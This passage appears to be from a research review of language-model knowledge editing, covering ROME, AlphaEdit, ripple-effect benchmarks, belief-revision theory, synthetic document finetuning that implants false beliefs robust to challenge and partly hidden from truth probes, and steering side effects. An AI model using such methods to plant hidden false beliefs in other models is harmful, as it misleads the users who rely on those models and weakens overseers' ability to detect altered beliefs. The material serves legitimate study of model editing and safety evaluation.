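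Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that this compromise is what causes damage, because the edits gain accuracy at the expense of preserved knowledge. AlphaEdit instead confines each change to directions that the preserved keys hardly use, known as their null space. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and break K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, which are directions, and its eigenvalues, which measure how heavily the keys use each direction. They keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix U, and compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying by P removes everything outside those directions, so PK₀ is close to zero and

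(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀.

In other words, the layer gives nearly the same output as before for every preserved key. The full update, including the projection, is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, to protect those too, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

Fang and colleagues prove that the edit leaves preserved knowledge intact, assuming eigenvalues of exactly zero, which rarely occur in practice. The proof covers only the keys in K₀, so it doesn't guarantee that the edit preserves knowledge the 100,000 facts don't represent.

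### What should follow from moving the Eiffel Tower

These formulas specify the new answer and minimize other changes. That is the wrong goal when the new belief has consequences for other beliefs. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, some other answers should change, some should stay the same, and some questions would have no correct answer.

| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer after the edit |
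|---|---|---|
| Which country is the tower in? | France | Italy |
| Which landmarks are in the same city? | The Louvre, Notre-Dame | The Colosseum, the Pantheon |
| How do I get there from the Louvre? | A short trip across Paris | A flight or a long train journey |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris | Paris |
| What is the tower made of? | Iron | Iron |
| Was it built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris? | Yes | Undetermined |
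| What stands on its old site? | The tower itself | Undetermined |

The last two answers depend on how the tower came to be in Rome. If engineers moved it there last year, its history in Paris stays the same and its old site is empty. If it was originally built in Rome, the World's Fair needed a different centrepiece and there is no old site. Both versions are coherent and equally consistent with "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

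Edited models tend to invent details that the edit doesn't imply. When Meng and colleagues used ROME to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false.

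### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines ripple effects as the further changes that an edit implies. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits built from the public database Wikidata. Half are recent facts, and the rest are false facts about randomly chosen or popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, covering both facts that should change and facts that should stay the same.

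They tested ROME, MEMIT and an earlier method, MEND, on models with up to 20 billion parameters. To make the test fair, they counted only edits that had succeeded on the target fact and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL, with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling as an illustration.

| Type of question | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
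|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The new sibling's own siblings | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Further fact about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Subject described indirectly | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Fact that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the model got these facts right before the edit, and the edit did not require them to change. The methods scored much higher, at least 87 per cent in every setting, when a question used another name for the subject.

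The logical consequences of an edit were especially hard to get right when the edit was about a popular subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. After Cohen and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the model correctly answered 53.8 per cent of questions about these consequences for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. The researchers suggest that popular subjects have more related facts to update.

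In 200 failures by a version of LLaMA edited with ROME, the model gave its original answer only 20.5 per cent of the time. It avoided answering 45 per cent of the time, for example by calling the matter "a mystery", and otherwise gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. An edit that fails to spread can therefore still disturb related knowledge.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. These are old models, but the comparison is still informative because the same model inferred more of the new fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt than when it was edited into the weights.

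*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this advantage and reports significantly better results than earlier methods on RippleEdits and on MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions. In one example, two edits change the trumpeter Benny Bailey's genre from jazz to doo-wop and the capital of the United States to Harrisville. The system must then name the capital of the country where Bailey's genre originated. EchoEdit builds a small graph of facts around each edit and uses a language model to write a rule for which facts to update or remove. A separate planner, trained on the output of a larger model, splits the question into steps, and the system answers each step using the graph.

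This is a practical way to get consistent answers, but much of the consistency comes from outside the weights, so it does not show that changing one stored fact in a model updates the others. The language model that writes the rule also has to determine which consequences follow, and any mistake becomes part of the edit.

The method in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) does put the new knowledge into the weights, by training a model on stories that introduce the new facts and on questions that combine them. Adding stories improved results on every dataset and with every training method tested, and the edited models lost no accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. However, like SAKE, the method uses examples of the kind of reasoning it is later tested on. *Memorizing is Not Enough* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes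 four levels at which a model can absorb a fact: memorising it, retrieving it, reasoning with it and associating it with other knowledge. ROME's high scores on CounterFact reflect only the first two levels.

### Is there a correct way to revise a belief?

Testing for ripple effects requires knowing which answers an edit should change, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that often nobody knows this. Editing a model raises the problem of belief revision, which is how a rational agent should change its beliefs after learning something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution, so there is no settled standard for what counts as a correct edit.

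Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but it is often unclear how to rank worlds by similarity. Hase and colleagues point out that even ordinary edits raise this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many places the prime minister might live instead.

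Hase and colleagues treat Bayesian reasoning, which updates probabilities based on evidence, as the best available standard. But Bayesian conclusions depend on the agent's prior beliefs, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An odd answer from an edited model could therefore come from faulty revision or from a reasonable inference based on its other beliefs. Edits also usually come without a source or a conversation to help interpret them. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and whether they meant the tower in Seattle.

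Another objection is that models may have no process for revising beliefs. They learn from fixed collections of text, so training never requires them to take in a new fact and work out what else must change. An edit may therefore raise the probability of one answer and do nothing else. Hase and colleagues also suggest that a model may simulate the many people who wrote its training text, which would make it unclear whose belief an edit changes.

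They still think people need to be able to control individual beliefs in models, so they built an artificial world in which the correct revision is known. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about 100,000 facts, some of them linked. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a small model of 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus and compared it with an ideal Bayesian agent that had seen the same data.

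The agent works by counting. If the corpus contains nₒ sentences giving o as the place where person s studied, the agent's probability for o is

P(o | s) = (1 + nₒ) / Σⱼ(1 + nⱼ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers j. To predict an occupation d, it considers every place u where the person might have studied:

P(d | s) = Σᵤ P(d | u) · P(u | s).

An edit counts as up to 1,000 new sentences saying that the person studied somewhere else. This changes P(u | s), and the second formula gives the exact effect on the person's probable occupation.

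Hase and colleagues made 5,000 edits using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that they restricted to a rank-one change in the same feed-forward matrices that ROME edits. The model learned the new fact every time. But when the agent's answer about a linked fact changed, the edited model matched the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. In one case, a change of university should have made "politician" the person's most likely occupation, but the model did not make this inference. It also did not assign a higher probability to a sentence stating that the new fact "is true".

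This result is stronger than the philosophical argument requires, because the edit did not produce the right consequences even with an exact standard of correctness. Vague goals therefore cannot be the only problem. But the model was tiny, and even before the edits it had not learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. They did not test ROME itself, although they cite work that finds this kind of fine-tuning competitive with it.

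### Describing the world in which the claim holds

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that the person making the edit can settle the open questions beforehand, as Slocum and colleagues do with their world descriptions. A description for the Eiffel Tower could state that Paris rejected Gustave Eiffel's design, Rome built the tower beside the Tiber in 1889, and the intended site in Paris remained a park. The last two rows of the table would then have definite answers.

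Any description will leave some things out. It might not mention what Paris built for the World's Fair instead, for example, and the model would have to fill that gap from its other beliefs. A test can still be fair if its questions are limited to matters that the description settles and facts that clearly have nothing to do with it. The reply therefore answers the complaints about missing context and many possible worlds well enough for testing, but only experiments can settle the objection that a model may have no way to revise its beliefs. The results with background stories are encouraging on this point, although that study was not designed as a reply to Hase and colleagues.

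ROME cannot use such a description directly, because it takes only a subject, a relation and a new object. An editor could break the description into separate facts and edit each one, or train the model on text that contains the whole description. The number of separate edits grows quickly, and each one changes weights the model also uses for other things.

### Damage from repeated edits

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeatedly editing the same model with ROME or MEMIT increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts and made the model forget earlier edits, until it broke down. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, attribute this breakdown to the gradual disruption of a few dominant directions in the model's weight matrices, on which its general abilities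 depend heavily.

Fang and colleagues compared the methods after making 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact prompts on which the model assigned the required answer a higher probability than the alternative.

| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8 | 11 | 89 |
| ROME | 64 | 61 | 49 |
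| MEMIT | 66 | 65 | 52 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 94 | 68 |

Each test compares two answers, so a model choosing at random would score about 50. ROME and MEMIT scored close to that on neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit does far better, but its score on neighbouring facts is 21 points below the unedited model's, despite the proof that it preserves knowledge. Fang and colleagues also found that general language abilities held steady through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

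*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of these scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. By 5,000 edits, all four models preferred the new answer only 48 or 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. By 10,000, GPT-J was back at 98 per cent and Llama 3 at 69, but the other two had not recovered. Suresh and Hariharan can't explain the recovery and say it may be an error in the evaluation. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, also fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, Llama 3 became much worse at telling harmful requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

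AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are structured differently. Even where it appeared to work, the models often wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, though they still scored high when choosing between two answers. Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a bug in the published code. Whatever the cause, a model that scores high for preferring "Rome" to "Paris" may still be unable to write a coherent paragraph about the tower.

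The limit differs in other tests. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after 2,000 successive edits, but that 10,000 edits made in one batch still work. In a medical study, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), models edited with AlphaEdit kept most of their general abilities after 100 edits, but LLaMA models edited with MEMIT scored zero on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and sometimes produced only random punctuation. The number of edits a model can tolerate evidently depends on the model, the kind of fact and how the edits are grouped.

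Papers on newer methods report better protection. Zhang and colleagues' method, REVIVE, shields the dominant directions from change, and they tested it with up to 20,000 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that MOSE preserves general abilities during repeated edits to short facts. But when *ManiEdit* (2026) tested MOSE on longer, free-text edits to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the edited model's accuracy on three language tasks fell to near zero by 500 edits. With ManiEdit's own method, accuracy on the same tasks stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of the unedited model's. MOSE's result is a reason to wait for independent tests of ManiEdit and REVIVE too, especially on the longer edits needed to describe a changed world.

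This damage hardly matters when changing one isolated fact, but it matters more for the plan of breaking a description into separate edits. If moving the Eiffel Tower took 20 edits, 100 changes of that size would take 2,000. That is enough to ruin a model edited with ROME or MEMIT and, in some tests, one edited with AlphaEdit.

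## Training on documents that assume a false fact

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model on full documents, so it can implant a description of a changed world all at once. SDF changes a model's beliefs more deeply than prompting or AlphaEdit when the implanted claim is plausible. If the claim contradicts basic knowledge, the model may act on it in one setting and reject it in another.

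### From a description to a training set

Slocum and colleagues built on a pipeline that Wang and colleagues described in April 2025, which starts with writing the description of the changed world. One of their false claims is that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The description credits the discovery to an invented researcher, Dr Elena Marconi, in 2018. It also includes an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans that explain the effect, and a Swiss hedge fund that profits from it. Fixing these details in advance helps separately written documents agree with one another.

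A language model then writes the documents in stages. It lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with specific ideas for each type, and turns the ideas into full documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adapts the same pipeline. The researchers drew 11 key facts from their description, then generated 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea led to between 1 and 10 documents.

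In the last step of Slocum and colleagues' version, the language model criticises and rewrites each document. One round of revision strengthened the implanted belief, but a second round gave no further benefit. Their documents average about 500 tokens, so a full set of 40,000 documents contains about 20 million tokens. Generating a set costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

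They then add 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune the model on the mixture, usually in a single pass. They use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

### Keeping the fact out of unrelated answers

A model trained only on the synthetic documents tends to bring up the new fact when it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous support from a US advisory committee. They then asked questions with little or no connection to the drug, such as what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and counted how often the model mentioned Relyvrio.

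This happens because nearly every training document is about the same subject, so a general bias towards that subject helps the model predict the text. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* describes a similar "priming" effect outside SDF, in which a model that learns a new fact applies it in unrelated contexts. Across 1,320 test passages, the probability that the model gave to key words before training predicted the effect.

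The tag that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each synthetic document reduces the problem because they leave it out of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The model therefore learns to predict text about the subject when the tag comes first, but it never learns to write the tag itself. Ordinary conversations do not contain the tag, so the model is less likely to raise the subject in them, although it can still use the fact when a question requires it. The web pages also help by giving the model examples of normal text on other subjects.

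The model believed the implanted fact less when Slocum and colleagues included the tag in the loss. With the full method, which leaves the tag out, unprompted mentions of the subject fell substantially but remained somewhat more common than in the original model.

### What makes the documents effective

Slocum and colleagues also tested how much the variety of the documents matters. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts generated them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the fact to related problems.

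Training a model on a fact in many settings seems to help it use the fact in new ones. However, some of the improvement may come from recall instead of inference, because 40,000 documents about hotter ovens probably mention some of the consequences that the tests cover.

The model usually adopted the false belief after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but implausible claims needed more. One such claim was that programmers commonly write an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip part of their code. After training on 40,000 different documents, the model gave answers to open questions that fitted this claim 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when 2,000 documents were repeated for the same amount of training.

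The realism of the documents had little effect on the model's belief. Replacing well-known institutions with invented ones, or removing them altogether, made no clear difference. Slocum and colleagues also labelled each document, at the top, as synthetic and intended to make a language model believe something false. The label weakened belief only in the most implausible claims, although the model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked about them.

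The belief did not form when Slocum and colleagues began the training conversations with an instruction to pretend the false claim was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave answers that fitted the claim. They suggest that it had learned to play a role, which left its ordinary answers unchanged. This fits Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that training a model to speak as a historical character barely changed its internal representations of what is true.

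### Comparing three methods

Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model takes up false facts by implanting 24 of them, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible the model was likely to find them. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training text ends.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
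| After the cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

For each fact, the researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 persuasive sets of instructions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and made a separate edit to the model for each one.

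They judged a belief by its generality (whether the model uses it in related tasks), its robustness (whether the model keeps it under scrutiny and argument) and its internal representation (whether truth probes classify it as true). The next table summarises SDF's results.

| Class | Used in related tasks | Kept under challenge | Read as true by a standard probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Yes, but the original model often gave matching answers too | Mostly | Mostly |
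| Before the cutoff | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Subtle | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Egregious | Less often in practical tasks | Often not | Less often |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Slocum and colleagues created many of the false claims in this class by denying that surprising real events had happened. The original model had not been trained on reports of these events, so it already tended to accept the false claims.

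Plausibility predicted success fairly well across all 24 facts. Before training, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answers. That probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation in most of the later belief scores. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted success much less well.

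### Using the fact in related tasks

SDF and prompting both led the model to use the false facts in practical tasks and in reasoning about indirect consequences, while AlphaEdit largely failed to do so. In one test, a user asked whether a master's course in finance should add classes on psychology and neuroscience or focus on quantitative methods. The model trained on the Fibonacci documents recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing Dr Marconi's research and the brain scans. The prompted model gave nearly the same answer. The model edited with AlphaEdit gave arguments for both options and did not mention the supposed discovery.

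SDF beliefs also carried over to other languages. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave answers that fitted the false facts equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which its developers designed for short facts. Like ROME, it relies on the activations at the subject's last token, which also carry information from the preceding words. A subject like "the amendment" is too vague to connect one edit with another, but a longer phrase that identifies the amendment adds noise to the edit. Slocum and colleagues tried many rewordings of each claim without consistent improvement. Their result shows that AlphaEdit is poorly suited to implanting a detailed story, but it doesn't establish how AlphaEdit would compare on a single simple fact.

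Prompting and SDF can produce similar results in these tests even when the model treats the fact differently. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports similar tests on the smaller Qwen3-8B. An answer counted as showing belief only if it used the false fact without naming the prompt as its source. The original model scored near zero when the fact was in its prompt, because it almost always said where the fact came from. Models trained with SDF presented the fact as their own knowledge.

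### Holding the belief under challenge

The difference between prompting and SDF became clearer when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They then asked about the Kansas vote, in which voters had in fact rejected the amendment. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, while the prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit now answered that voters had rejected it.

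In another test, a second language model argued against the false fact over four turns. The SDF model defended the Kansas result by citing high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the invented description. The prompted model eventually admitted that its account was "problematic". For most of the facts, SDF models still held the false belief after the debate, while prompted models often gave it up.

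Thinking for longer made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Its belief in these facts did not decline consistently over up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model went from accepting a fact to rejecting it, or the reverse, in at most 10 per cent of cases. This may be because its training had never rewarded it for questioning well-established beliefs, so the result may not hold for later models.

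Slocum and colleagues also tested whether SDF models are only pretending to believe a false fact. They told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The model often stopped pretending. In the same situations, SDF models kept to the false fact much more often for the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff. An SDF model that was only pretending would have had the same reason to stop, so this is some of the best evidence that SDF changes more than the model's outputs.

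Detailed evidence weakened belief in the implanted fact more than argument did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts. But a search that returned the false account shifted the original model's beliefs about as much, even though that model had known the truth. The models gave great weight to any authoritative text they were shown. If a model gave up the implanted fact after such a search, that does not show its belief was shallow.

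### The inverse-cube law of gravity

The egregious facts gave less stable results, most clearly the claim about gravity. Under Newton's law, the force between two masses is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which Newton had discovered F = Gm₁m₂/r³. Under the false law, doubling the distance would reduce the force to an eighth rather than a quarter.

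When asked to solve physics problems, the model used the inverse-cube law. The change also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a passage that stated the law and asked what was false in it, the model could identify the law as the mistake.

The wording of the second request partly explains the difference, because it tells the model that the passage contains an error and so gives it a reason to look for one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of request usually failed to expose the more plausible claims. For example, when researchers showed the SDF model its own account of the Kansas vote and told it that another model with false beliefs had written it, the SDF model quibbled about when the resulting abortion ban took effect and repeated that the amendment had passed.

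A more likely explanation is that the original law remained available in the weights, and that the type of request influenced which law the model used. The original law has a great deal of other knowledge to support it. For a planet in a circular orbit, setting the gravitational force equal to the force needed to keep the planet on its circle gives

T ∝ r^((n+1)/2),

where T is the time the planet takes to go round the Sun and n is the power of distance in the law of gravity. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. Under the real law, with n = 2, its year lasts about 30^1.5, or 164, Earth years. With n = 3 it would last 30², or 900. The orbit would also be unstable, so a slight disturbance would send Neptune spiralling inwards or outwards.

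A description can explain away some of these conflicts, but it can't cover every fact about tides, satellites and eclipses that the model has learned. By contrast, the Kansas claim conflicts with one event and its aftermath. This probably explains much of the difference between the classes, although Slocum and colleagues did not test it by counting the facts that each claim contradicts.

The model relies on the inverse-cube law when nobody asks whether the law is true, so it does not simply disbelieve it. But it does not fully believe the law either, because the working definition of belief requires a model to act on a claim consistently. A steered model's output can be mixed in the same way. SDF would appear to have worked if a researcher tested only physics problems, and to have failed if they tested only the critique. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes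 more generally that beliefs implanted with SDF raise the same doubts about role-playing and sensitivity to context as a model's other beliefs.

### What truth probes can tell apart

Slocum and colleagues trained standard truth probes on 200 statements about how to classify real people, companies and other things, using activations from layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model. They then tested the probes on pairs of statements about each implanted fact, one true and one false, and counted a pair as a success for the implanted belief only if the probe labeled the false statement as true and the true one as false.

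SDF succeeded on most pairs, except those for the most egregious false facts. Prompting also succeeded, even though prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged. A positive result from this kind of probe therefore cannot distinguish a lasting belief from a temporary response to instructions.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using what they call adversarial probes. They trained these probes on examples that included implanted falsehoods, not only ordinary facts, so the probes might detect whatever distinguishes the falsehoods from the truth. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 subjects they had implanted nothing about. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out.

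The true implanted facts are an important control. Without them, a probe could succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents, whether or not it was true. Including them means the probe must detect a difference that is specific to false facts and also holds for a subject absent from its training data.

The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on all the false events dated after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five dated before it. For the events the probes missed, Slocum and colleagues conclude that no single direction in the activations separates the falsehood from genuine knowledge. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, which comes from one layer of one small model. A probe on a different layer, or a more complex classifier, might still find a difference.

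Removing the true implanted facts from the probes' training data helped the probes detect more of the false events from before the cutoff. SDF therefore has its own detectable effect on the model's activations, separate from any sign that a claim is false.

Slocum and colleagues warn that a distinguishable representation does not necessarily mean disbelief. A person may remember which facts came from a particular textbook without doubting any of them. To see what one adversarial probe was detecting, they broke its direction down into features, the kind of pattern that Anthropic strengthened to make Golden Gate Claude. Some features responded to false claims about history and geography, as expected of a truth probe. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to things being normal rather than unusual.

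The last group may come from the wording of the synthetic documents, which used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe may have learned to detect facts that the documents described as surprising. The features for hypothetical scenarios are harder to dismiss, because they could mean that the model stores some implanted facts more like suppositions than knowledge.

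Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief in another way. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in the middle of the model would affect its final output. For an activation h at a given layer, the lens computes

y = LN(Jh)Wᵀ,

where J is a matrix fitted for that layer, and LN and W are the model's own final rescaling and conversion to token scores. The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the result. These words were prominent when an SDF model processed a false fact that it had not been trained on, but not when it processed its own implanted fact. This suggests that SDF had changed how the model treated one claim without making it accept falsehoods in general. The measure can only detect doubts that correspond to particular words, however.

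### How far the change spreads

One set of experiments used truth probes on two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, to check whether SDF also changes how a model represents statements that depend on the implanted fact. The experiments used three false claims and, for each one, 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true. For example, if astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools would probably have updated their science lessons by 2025. The table shows the average change in the probe's probability for each kind of statement after SDF.

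| Implanted claim | 3B, the claim | 3B, its consequences | 8B, the claim | 8B, its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Arithmetic that varies from place to place | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, the consequences became more probable in all three cases, but the probabilities of unrelated statements also shifted, such as one comparing how long sloths and dolphins can hold their breath. In the larger model, these control beliefs shifted less, but the change spread to the consequences in only one of the three cases. The samples are small, and the dwarf planet already had a probability of at least 0.85 before training, which left little room for an increase. Still, the results suggest that a change that spreads well to a claim's consequences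 may also affect unrelated beliefs more.

The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were mixed, but Slocum and colleagues found that SDF generalises widely. In their main tests, they used a much larger model and judged its written answers, whereas the probes scored isolated statements. A model may be able to work out a consequence of the false fact when a task requires it, even if it did not already represent that consequence as true.

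The kind of claim probably matters too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) reports using SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the attitudes the models expressed on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour in practical tasks. Training on political conversations that stated liberal or conservative views outright did affect results on a later task that measured gender bias.

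This result does not necessarily contradict the belief-depth study. Slocum and colleagues chose tasks whose correct answers depended on the implanted fact, such as choosing the temperature setting in an oven's software. Facts about factory farming alone do not determine what a model should do, because the model also needs a view about how much animal suffering matters. SDF may therefore be better at giving a model facts to use than at changing its values through those facts.

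### Damage to other beliefs

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) proposes judging SDF partly by coherence, meaning whether the model keeps its unrelated beliefs and preferences. The experiments with Llama 3 give some reason for concern, because SDF made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at separating plainly true statements from plainly false ones. Before training, the average probability it gave the true statements was 0.88 higher than the average for the false ones. This gap fell to 0.78 after SDF on the baking claim, 0.73 after SDF on the dwarf planet claim and 0.67 after SDF on the variable arithmetic claim.

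Training the same model on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, so fine-tuning alone does not seem to cause the reduction. But training on correct solutions to math problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so a change of subject or style can have a similar effect. The experiments therefore do not establish that the false content caused the reduction.

Sutradhar and Roger found a related problem in Qwen3-8B. They gave models the names of 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, and measured how likely each model was to call them real. The fictional names included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, such as the Ondari River. They then calculated

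separation = average p(real) for real things − average p(real) for fictional things,

which is 1 for a model that tells them apart perfectly and 0 for one that cannot. Models that had learned a single false fact through SDF lost much of the original model's ability to distinguish real things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within the margin of error, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the damage.

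The loss may be avoidable. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact in a labelled part of the prompt before each document, so that the model would believe any fact later placed there. On simple questions about facts it had never seen in training, the rate of belief rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 86 per cent after training on 10,000 facts. This model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, but it gave up its false beliefs more readily when challenged than the models trained on one fact each.

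## What steering changes besides its target

Training a model on a false fact can damage its unrelated beliefs. Steering, which adds a vector while the model runs, can also have side effects, such as changing how much detail the model gives, how openly it admits doubt and which political opinions it agrees with. Most studies of these effects use vectors for behaviours or concepts instead of single facts, so they are only indirect evidence of what a belief edit would do.

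### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures how steering one behaviour affects many others. Its list of 67 behaviours includes asking clarifying questions, giving examples and refusing borderline requests. The experiments used three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B).

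The steering vector for each behaviour was built in the usual way, from about 50 pairs of prompts that expressed or suppressed the behaviour, and scaled to a standard length. It was added at a middle layer, at every position in the prompt and the answer. A vector was kept only if it changed the behaviour it was built for in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours without a usable vector stayed in the study as possible side effects of steering with the other vectors.

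Some behaviours can appear only in certain conversations. A model has no reason to refuse to fix a sorting function, for example. Ong and colleagues therefore used 96 prompts from six kinds of situation, such as coding problems, upset customers and borderline harmful requests. For each vector, they found the range of strengths, negative and positive, over which the text stayed coherent. They generated four answers to every prompt at each of five strengths in that range, or about 128,000 answers per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

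Let s_jp(α, σ) be the score for behaviour j on prompt p, in sample σ at strength α. While steering behaviour i, the researchers fitted a straight line to the 20 scores for each prompt. Its slope is

β_ijp = Σ (α − ᾱ) s_jp(α, σ) / Σ (α − ᾱ)²,

where ᾱ is the average strength and both sums run over all strengths and samples. Averaging the slopes over the P = 96 prompts gives

M_ij = (1/P) Σₚ β_ijp,

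which is one entry in the "cross-effect matrix". A positive entry means that steering towards i increases j. Because the usable range of strengths differs between vectors, Ong and colleagues report w_i M_ij, the change in score over the whole range, where w_i is the width of the range.

### Separating side effects from noise

For each Gemma model, they tested 3,432 pairs of a steered behaviour and another behaviour. Even if steering had no side effects, testing each pair at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about 170 false alarms. They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks all m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

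p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k/m.

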